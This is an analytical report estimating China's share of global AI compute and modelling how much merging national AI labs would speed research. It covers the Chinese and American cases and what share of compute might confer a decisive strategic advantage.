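DeepCent, the fictional leading Chinese lab, is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader decides to nationalise AI research, and over the next year the best researchers from other companies join a collective that DeepCent leads. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are still finishing earlier work. By the end of 2026 they also share their trained models and divide jobs between their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments.

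From mid-2026, the collective uses almost half of China's compute, or about 6% of the world's total. More than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone, a secure campus at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, and that share rises above 90% by the end of the year. By February 2027, the zone has the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, or 40% of the country's compute.

The rest of China's compute stays outside the national project partly because it runs services throughout the economy, especially recommendation systems for internet companies and social networks. Much of it is also in small clusters scattered around the country. Some new chips go to other uses because companies had already placed large orders for them and don't want to give everything to the project.

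Dean forecasts that at the end of 2027 China will still have 12–13% of the world's compute, but will devote 90% of its compute to developing advanced AI. The national effort would therefore have about 12% of the world's compute, or 12 million H100e. It is unclear how much the portion devoted to advanced AI would have grown since late 2024, because Dean gives the earlier figure as 20% in one place and 40% in another.

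In this story the project's share doubles from 6% to 12%, while the country's share hardly changes because pooling only affects what China's chips are used for. Even at 12%, the project is well below the 20% that Dean gives the leading American company before any merger.

### Why the estimates run from 5% to 15%

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This estimate includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought, but excludes smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

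ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of these and gets 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Its 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. For smuggling, the table uses a newer and higher estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and it uses ChinaTalk's figures for the rest.

| Chips counted, end of 2025 | H100e | Running total | Share of 20 million |
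|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | 0.46 million | 2% |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 million | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 2.02 million | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 3.05 million | 15% |

Most of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. The 10% figure, which covers chips physically in China, has some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China.

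The estimate for chips rented abroad is the least certain. ChinaTalk puts it at 0.6 million to 1.8 million H100e. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino checks this figure by estimating how much computing China's chatbots, business software, surveillance systems and training runs need. He also arrives at 2.8 million H100e, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his calculation appears to count some of the idle chips twice. He starts with 237,000 H100e working on inference at any moment and divides by 55% to allow for idle chips. After adding 128,000 for training, he divides the total by 20%, his guess at the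 fraction of all Chinese chips in use at a given time. Dividing only the compute at work by 20% gives about 1.4 million, and the true fraction could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

Other estimates use samples of large computers instead of whole stocks of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 15% of the performance in its sample was in China. *Compute Power by Geography*, a Visuals for Humans chart based on a version of Epoch AI's data with 482 clusters with known locations, gives China 10.8% and the United States 77.6%.

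China's true share could be higher or lower than these samples suggest. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds, since they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computers. But the sample also misses many American clusters. And because the samples count compute by location, they leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

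China's share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's database of chip owners but measures the chips by the electricity they draw, and gets about 11% for China. This is much higher than 5%, probably mainly because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of arithmetic.

Measuring chips by arithmetic speed also undervalues the ones China bought for inference. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the US export limits of the time, with about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, though according to ChinaTalk an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the chips inside China would come to about 3.3 million H100e, or 15% of the world total.

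The Chinese government publishes its own total, which Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives as 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026. One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. The article doesn't specify the precision of these operations. The total is equivalent to 2.2 million H100e if they use 16-bit numbers, or 1.1 million if they use 8-bit numbers. A government speech that a ChinaTalk reader pointed out gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. Assuming 16-bit numbers, that is 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to the 2 million in the table.

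### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei makes most of the AI compute that China produces. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the about 23 million H100e that Nvidia will ship. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

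Huawei's main constraint is its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it in late 2024, just before American export controls took effect, and Huawei is using up the last of its share in 2026. About half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory. Another 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

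If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to about 11 million H100e, still far below Nvidia's.

The processors themselves are easier to make. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. It expected SMIC's advanced factories to handle 60,000 a month in 2026.

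### Legal imports and smuggling

The US loosened its export controls in January 2026, when it began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

In July, deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were negligible even though more buyers had licences, according to Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing was also holding the chips back. It let in the first H200s only in August, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China.

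Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had stopped and that Nvidia had no current plans for more, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, China got 60,000 to 96,000. Those chips provide about 0.2% of the AI compute that makers had sold worldwide by then.

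Smuggling has probably brought in more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI first added up the cases in court documents and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and combined the result with an estimate based on the number of black-market sellers in China and how much each one sells.

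The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. At the top of that range, China would have had about 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, not counting any chips it rented abroad.

Despite this uncertainty, *AI 2027* seems to have been nearly right about how much compute China would have. Adding half a year of Chinese production, and of smuggling at the 2025 rate, to the 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 gives about 2.8 million in mid-2026, against the scenario's 3 million. The scenario overestimated how many chips Huawei would make but underestimated how powerful each one would be, so the errors largely cancelled out. It was further off on the rest of the world, since its figures imply a world total of 25 million H100e in mid-2026, but chipmakers had sold about 33 million. China's share was therefore 8% or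 9%, rather than the 12% the scenario implied.

### A data centre in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much smaller than the scenario's Centralized Development Zone. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its size from satellite images of buildings and cooling towers and from company and government statements. The site has had about 81,000 H100e since August 2026 and should reach 104,000 by late December and 141,000 in early 2028.

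That is 7% of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to an Epoch AI report from 6 November. It is also less than 3% of China's total compute. The scenario's zone would need about 19 sites as big as Horinger will be in December.

Horinger is also inefficient. It provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, while OpenAI's data centres provided about 900 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. The big cloud companies are spending about $29,000 for each H100e that chipmakers sell this year. China could afford many more sites like Horinger, but each would add little to its share of the world's compute.

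### Low, middle and high cases

The gain from merging depends on how much compute the largest Chinese company has, and nobody seems to have published an estimate. ByteDance is the most likely candidate. It invested 150 billion yuan in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to EqualOcean's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. Alibaba's total investment, including any outside AI, was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

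ByteDance's original plan for 2026 included 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) for AI processors. At $30,000 per H100e, that would buy about 400,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what China probably added in 2026. The company has since raised its total budget to more than 200 billion yuan, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*, and it also rents a lot of compute abroad. The table assumes that the largest holder has 30% of China's compute, with 20% and 40% as alternatives.

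In the low case, the project holds half of China's compute, as it does in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. In the high case, it holds 90%, as Dean expects by late 2027.

| End of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | Legal imports and Huawei's chips | All chips in China | All chips in China and those rented abroad |
| China's compute (H100e) | 1.1 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |
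| **China's share of the world, before and after pooling** | **5%** | **10%** | **15%** |
| Portion that the project gets | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Largest holder before pooling (H100e) | 0.4 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Project (H100e) | 0.6 million | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |
| **Project's share of the world** | **3%** | **7%** | **14%** |
| **Gain from merging** | **1.3** | **2.3** | **4.5** |

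The middle case seems the most likely, though a determined government could perhaps get more than 70%. Even then, the gain would be at most 3.3, about the same as from merging the five American labs. But the merged labs would have held 38% of the world's compute. China's project would have had 1.4 million H100e in the middle case, a little less than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI alone.

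By the end of 2026, the comparison would be worse for China. It would have about 2.1 million H100e in the low case, 3.7 million in the middle case and 6.4 million in the high case, or 4%, 7% and 12% of the 53 million sold worldwide. These estimates assume that Chinese factories meet Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, smuggling continues at the 2025 rate, and the compute that China rents abroad grows as fast as the world's stock.

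A project that got 70% of the compute in the middle case would have 2.6 million H100e, less than half of what OpenAI or Anthropic will probably have. In the high case, it would have 5.8 million, about as much as either company. The customs-based estimate of 10% suggests that the middle case may be too low for 2026, but even at 10% the project would have about 3.7 million.

The high case also depends on chips that Beijing doesn't control. ChinaTalk says that delays over long distances would stop Chinese developers from using chips abroad for large training runs. This is probably too pessimistic, since developers already train models across distant sites. The legal risk seems more serious. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report from the American investment firm Wing VC, says that the US extended its licensing rules in May 2026 to buyers anywhere with a Chinese parent company. If China announced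 a national AI project, Washington could restrict rentals as well, which would put about a third of the compute in the high case at risk.

### How much pooling would help

Pooling would fix a weakness. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes a Chinese industry that divides its chips among dozens of developers, a situation state media call the "Hundred Model War". Even 10% of the world's compute doesn't support a very large training run if it is split among that many companies.

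But the project would have to combine Nvidia chips of several generations with Huawei's and those of about ten smaller Chinese makers. CANN, Huawei's software for running AI on its chips, is much less mature than Nvidia's, and developers complain of bugs, poor documentation and frequent crashes. According to Epoch AI's study of the company, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

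Many Chinese companies have responded by training models on their Nvidia chips and using Huawei's chips to run them. A national project could do the same on a larger scale, using all the best Nvidia chips in the country for training. That might help more than the gain of 2.3 suggests, because the best chips would no longer be divided among competitors. The project's total would still overstate its strength against an American lab with the same number of H100e, since the H100e figures assume Huawei's chips reach their rated speed.

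### What Beijing has done so far

China's government is connecting the country's compute but has not merged the labs. The policy began with the "East Data, West Compute" programme, which moves computing to western regions with cheap land and energy. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme's target was 300 EFLOPS of national capacity by 2025. That target counts operations on 32-bit numbers, so it isn't comparable with the newer official totals.

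In December 2025 China switched on a research network that links data centres in 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical fibre. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment, repeats a claim that the linked sites reach 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The claim is hard to judge without knowing which workloads the operators tested.

A top-level decision in April 2026 made the national computing network one of six infrastructure networks, along with water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipelines and logistics. Xinhua describes a plan for eight national hubs and ten clusters, with a central platform that connects computing services in 31 provincial-level regions. More than 10,000 businesses use the platform's marketplace, which offers services from over 200 providers. According to China Daily's *National computing grid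 to become 'public utility'* (2026), officials and engineers presented a plan in July to join the country's computing into one grid over several decades, with the aim of making AI compute as easy to use as switching on a light.

Xinhua writes that the platform will "centrally pool" the nation's computing resources. The platform would be a public utility that spreads compute among as many users as possible, whereas the DeepCent collective in *AI 2027* takes compute away from most users. These plans don't give any one lab first claim on the country's chips or call for ByteDance and Alibaba to share their models.

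The network could still make a later merger easier. The government would already have a list of much of the country's compute, fast links between the main sites, and staff who know how to assign work to them. It also decides which companies may import foreign chips, as it showed with the H200. So China could probably start pooling faster than the United States, where the president has no clear power to take over companies' computers. But it is unclear how long China would take to get useful work out of such a mixture of chips.

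### Could China catch up after 2030?

The case that China could catch up rests on three industries where it is growing quickly or already strong. The first is memory. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was producing 5,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month at the end of 2025 and is forecast to produce 100,000 a month in 2028. On optimistic assumptions about all of China's memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least 13 times as much as this year.

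China is also good at chip packaging, and Huawei plans to use this to get around its lack of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its technique, LogicFolding, stacks layers of processor circuits. Huawei hopes that by 2031 two layers of its older circuits will fit as many transistors into the same area as one layer of the most advanced circuits. American export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers.

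Electricity may be China's other advantage. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang already use their wind and solar power for computing, and a country with plenty of power can use inefficient chips. If American companies run short of electricity while China does not, Horinger's poor efficiency would matter less.

Chinese companies might also spend far more. According to Aesop Academy (2026), Bloomberg reported in May that ByteDance was considering investing up to $70 billion in 2026. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so most would need money from other sources.

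LogicFolding is risky. Huawei will try it on phone chips first and doesn't plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a phone chip that is made without defects 70% of the time. At the same defect rate, only 12% of AI processors six times as large would work, and only about 1% of stacks of two would. Nvidia should also have stacked chips in 2028, with denser circuits in each layer.

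Even if Huawei made 15 million H100e in 2030, that would not by itself raise China's share. Nvidia alone will probably ship nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia's shipments then stayed flat and nobody else made any chips, Huawei would account for 13% of new compute in 2030, close to China's share today. Chinese production would then have to grow twice as fast as everyone else's for three years in a row to overtake the rest of the world's output. China's share of the total stock would take longer to catch up, because the stock would include the chips others had already bought.

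Europe 2031 assumes that China's share, measured by power, will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. This seems reasonable if the export controls hold. China would probably get a much larger share only if it built its own advanced chipmaking machines, which Epoch AI doesn't expect before 2030, or if a war stopped production in Taiwan. But a war would hurt China's chip supply too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain.

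## Would several times more compute make the merged project several times faster?

Even with three to five times the compute, a merged American project would probably do research only about twice as fast as the largest lab would alone. This advantage would shrink over the next few years. The merger is equivalent to between six months and a little over a year of compute growth. Bad management or a matching merger in China could cancel much of this advantage.

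### The gain as time

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year. A merger that multiplied its compute by four would therefore give it at once what it would otherwise have had a year later. The general rule is

years gained = log(gain from merging) ÷ log(growth per year)

| What merges at the end of 2026 | Gain from merging | Time gained if compute grows fourfold a year | Time gained if it grows 2.6-fold a year |
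|---|---|---|---|
| The largest lab and half of the other four labs' compute | 2.1 | 6 months | 9 months |
| All five labs | 3.2 | 10 months | 15 months |
| All AI compute in the United States | 4.8 | 14 months | 20 months |

The last row is close to the year that Berg and Ho expected from consolidation alone. The 2.6-fold column uses the recent growth rate of the world's compute stock. A merger saves more time when compute grows slowly, because the lab would have needed longer to reach the same size by buying compute.

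Merging would give the project a one-time increase in compute. Suppose the five labs merge with 47% of the world's running compute and keep that share while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year. If the largest lab had stayed independent, with 15%, and kept growing fourfold a year, it would have reached 47% in a little over two and a half years. The merged project would have 3.1 times as much compute as the independent lab at the start, twice as much after one year and 1.3 times as much after two. The independent lab might not have kept up that pace, and then the advantage would last longer. But a project with half of the world's compute can at most double its share, and after that its compute can grow only as fast as chipmakers can supply the world.

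A year of compute growth alone also brings less than a year of AI progress, at least at first. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and compute for the rest. On that basis, the ten months of compute growth from merging five labs would bring only about five months of progress, once the project had trained a model with the added compute.

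The rest would have to come from faster research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizons. This makes sense if developers also need more and more compute to find better algorithms.

### The gain as research speed

A simple way to describe research is

research speed = compute^*a* × labour^*b*

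Labour means the people and AI systems doing the research. The exponents *a* and *b* measure how strongly research speed depends on each input. If *a* is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times the compute. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same labour, 4.5 times the compute gives 4.5^0.5, or about 2.1, times the speed.

Nobody knows the right exponent. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI-testing non-profit METR, Thomas Kwa assumes that *a* and *b* add up to between 0.8 and 1, and that labour accounts for 12% to 35% of that sum. This puts the exponent on compute between about 0.5 and 0.9. Kwa calls his assumed values educated guesses, which he took from other models and from asking around.

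A second estimate comes from how labs divide their budgets. A lab that spends efficiently will buy compute until another dollar of compute adds no more to research than another dollar of salaries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that each input's exponent then equals its share of the research budget. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute was most of the rest, its exponent was about 0.67, and it is probably higher now that labs spend so much more on chips.

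| Exponent on compute | Basis | Speed with 3.2 times the compute | Speed with 4.5 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | People matter more than chips | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | Low end of METR's range | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.67 | Compute's share of costs in 2024 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | High end of METR's range | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The extra speed fades because a faster project reaches the harder problems sooner. Both METR and Tadepalli assume that each improvement in software takes more research than the last.

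Suppose research effort doubles every year, as it would with fourfold compute growth, an exponent of 0.5 and a constant staff. A merger that multiplies compute by 4.5 would make software improve 2.1 times as fast on the first day, but only 1.4 times as fast after a year and 1.15 times after two. After one year, the project's software would be about eight months ahead of where it would have been without the merger, and the lead would slowly approach 13 months. The first formula also gives 13 months for a gain of 4.5. This calculation favors the merger because it assumes that the project's compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

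### How far does compute limit AI research?

Most of the evidence comes from a debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any new chips. Sceptics argue that a lab with millions of AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. If they are right, both extra chips and a merger are more valuable.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptics' argument with a more flexible formula, in which the parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the simple one above. When ρ is below zero, a fixed number of chips limits how fast research can go, however many brilliant researchers work on it. Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15.

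The table uses the same formula to show what a merger would add. It gives labour and compute equal weight, as Forethought does, and covers research labour at today's level and at a thousand times that level, which AI researchers might make possible.

| ρ | Maximum speed with today's compute | Effect of 4.5 times the compute with today's labour | Effect of 4.5 times the compute with a thousand times the labour |
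|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 2.1 times faster | 2.1 times faster |
| −0.2 | 32 times today's | 2.0 times faster | 3.2 times faster |
| −0.4 | 6 times today's | 1.9 times faster | 4.0 times faster |
| −1 | twice today's | 1.6 times faster | 4.5 times faster |

With today's research labour, the merged project would be about twice as fast, whichever value is right. Once AI has made research labour abundant, a merger could bring a much larger speedup, because chips would be the scarce input.

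Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. A value of −0.4 would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only sixfold. That seems too low, given how much they could gain by designing better experiments and running smaller ones. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could produce progress equal to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

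The best direct attempt to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other gave two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on staff, wages, chips and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, where a value above 1 means two inputs are good substitutes and 0 means neither can replace the other.

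Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its best model. These experiments have needed more compute as models have grown, and the elasticity came out at about zero. We can't tell from the data which version is right, because they include only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

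If progress depends on large experiments, a merged project would have to choose between running more of them and making them larger. With 3.2 times the compute, it could run 3.2 times as many experiments near the size of today's best models. But if it trained a model 3.2 times as large, it could run only as many experiments at the new scale as were possible at the old scale before the merger.

These large experiments may not be so important. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the improvement may come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale. If so, more compute would make the algorithms themselves more valuable.

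The newest models do not settle the question. Tadepalli finds a software explosion in 49% of simulations, but counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute their experiments need. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) finds that further gains in automated coding matter less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments, but adds that a project with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise. A lab could improve the data by giving its teams random amounts of compute and staff, or more cheaply by asking managers how much faster they would go with twice as much of each.

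An exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 seems reasonable for now, so merging the five labs would about double the speed. The exponent is probably rising, because chips increasingly do the research work as well as run the experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI did all the research, 4.5 times the compute would increase both the labour and the compute for experiments, and Kwa's exponents would give 3.3 to 4.5 times the speed.

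In a software explosion, the advantage also wouldn't fade in the same way. If progress from one level of AI to the next took weeks, no lab could buy many new chips in the meantime, and the merged project would pass through every stage faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI does not yet speed up research enough for this. By their rough calculation, each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities has increased research productivity by about 9%. That effect would need to reach 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it has been rising.

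### Would the merged project use its compute as well?

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the merged project is as well run as the lab it replaces. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question this in Forethought's analysis of a single Western project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025. They argue that a national project would probably be more bureaucratic and that having fewer independent projects could reduce innovation. They conclude that it is unclear whether the gain from pooling compute would outweigh these losses.

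They don't put numbers on the losses, but we can calculate how large a loss would cancel the merger's benefit. With an exponent of 0.5, merging all five labs makes research 1.8 times as fast as at the leading lab, so the benefit would disappear if the project were 44% less productive with the same compute. If the project got only half of the other labs' compute, a 31% loss would be enough. Losses of that size seem possible in the first year, when staff would be changing employers and rewriting software for unfamiliar chips. They seem less likely to last, unless the government imposed security rules that kept researchers from sharing results or drove many of them to quit.

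The loss of independent ideas is harder to judge. Five labs can try five different approaches, and if four fail, the labs behind them can copy the one that works. A single project could also try several approaches, but its leaders would have to keep funding teams they disagreed with, and no rival would prove the leaders wrong.

People who favour merging reply that five labs waste effort by solving the same problems in secret. This is surely true, since the leading labs are so close together. But the estimate that 3.2 times the compute nearly doubles the speed already includes this saving, because it assumes that the added chips do new work instead of repeating old experiments. Sharing the labs' existing secrets would be an additional gain, though probably a modest one if the other labs are only a month or two behind.

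Combining talent could speed the project up further. Kwa's exponents imply that it would be 2.5 to 3.2 times as fast if it also had 3.2 times as many researchers, all as good as the leading lab's. The best researchers may matter most. Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a small survey that Forethought reports, eight AI researchers estimated how fast a lab would make progress if every employee were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times as fast as a lab where everyone was average.

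A merger would fall far short of that, because the top labs already employ many of the best people and a national project might not keep them all. But it could put the best researchers from five labs in charge of the most important experiments, which could make up for a fair amount of bureaucracy.

### If China merges too

Hadshar and Davidson's other main doubt is about how rivals would react. An American merger might prompt China to merge its own projects, and China might do so faster and more efficiently. China might also try harder to steal the American project's models, or blockade Taiwan to slow the United States down. A single project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but it would also be a more tempting target.

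They think the lead matters partly because a country that is far ahead has time to pause for safety work before building superintelligence. But a government that had merged its labs to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. Their best guess is that merging would do little to improve America's chances of developing advanced AI first. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the compute to compete or if the American merger is surprisingly efficient.

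The table below shows China's shortage of compute, based on the middle estimates for both countries at the end of 2026 and the assumption that the same proportion of chips is running in China as elsewhere.

| | Largest American lab or project (H100e) | Largest Chinese company or project (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges | 6.1 million | 0.9 million | 7 to 1 |
| Only the United States merges | 19.8 million | 0.9 million | 22 to 1 |
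| Only China merges | 6.1 million | 2.0 million | 3 to 1 |
| Both merge | 19.8 million | 2.0 million | 10 to 1 |

When both countries merge, the ratio changes according to a simple rule:

ratio after = ratio before × (American gain from merging ÷ Chinese gain from merging)

Merging multiplies the American project's compute by 3.2 and the Chinese project's by 2.3, so the ratio of American to Chinese compute rises by a factor of about 1.4. If compute grows fourfold a year, the American merger adds ten months to the lead in compute, and China's merger cancels seven of those months. If research speed scales with compute to the power of 0.5, the American advantage in research speed rises from a factor of about 2.6 to 3.1. Bureaucracy could cancel an improvement this small.

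Whether the American lead grows depends on how completely each country merges its compute and how scattered that compute was beforehand. If the American project got only half of the other labs' compute, its gain would be 2.1, and the American lead would be slightly smaller after both mergers than before. The lead would also shrink, even with a complete merger of the five American labs, if the largest Chinese company has only 20% of China's compute and the Chinese project gets 90%, instead of the 30% and 70% the table assumes. China's gain would then be 4.5.

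Still, the United States would be well ahead in every row of the table. Hadshar and Davidson wrote before most of this data existed, and China's response now seems less of a threat to the American lead than they feared. The data also weakens the argument for merging to beat China, since the largest American lab already has about three times as much compute as a merged Chinese project would. Hadshar and Davidson's main objection to merging, that it would put too much power in one organisation, is a separate issue.

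## What share is said to be decisive, and would a merged project reach it?

Nobody seems to have worked out what share of the world's AI compute would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Writers on the subject instead cite more than half of world economic output, 30% of the important research, much larger training runs, or a lead of between a few months and three years. If compute stands in for these measures, a complete merger of the five leading American labs at the end of 2026 would fall just short of half but meet some of the easier tests. A pooled Chinese project would meet none of the tests.

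### More than half of world output

The one-half figure comes from Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It refers to GDP, not compute.

Davidson assumes AI that can do both mental and physical work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would keep getting faster. When growth speeds up with size, the larger of two economies grows faster, so the ratio between them keeps rising, whereas it would stay constant if both grew at the same steady rate.

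Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country that produced more than half could stop trading with the rest and still outgrow them. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

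But more than half would not be enough by itself. No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first. The leader would also have to stop other countries from copying its technology, which Davidson finds the most convincing objection. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. One national project could refuse sales that five competing labs would make, so a merger might do a lot to help a country outgrow the world, even if it added no chips.

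Having half of the world's compute is also very different from having half of its output. In Restrepo's model, output becomes proportional to compute only in the long run, once AI can do all valuable work. Today the United States has about 72% of the world's compute and a quarter of its output. At roughly $29,000 per H100e, including buildings, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would cost about $1.5 trillion, while Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion.

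Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital. If it bought $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson had expected capital to double only about once a year immediately after human-level AI, though he now thinks faster growth is more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need nine years, and its monopoly would probably end long before then. The same calculation applies to a merged national project, but the project would have the government's help, while a private company would probably have to fight the government.

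### Several times the next rival's compute

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that a country's AI strength depends on how much compute it concentrates in one project. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%, but Google had about 15% and OpenAI 5–10%. If China put 10% of the world's compute into one project while the leading American developer had 15–20%, the American lead in compute would be modest, despite the five-to-one gap between the countries. The article doesn't give a decisive ratio. It forecasts that China will be three to six months behind in AI through 2028.

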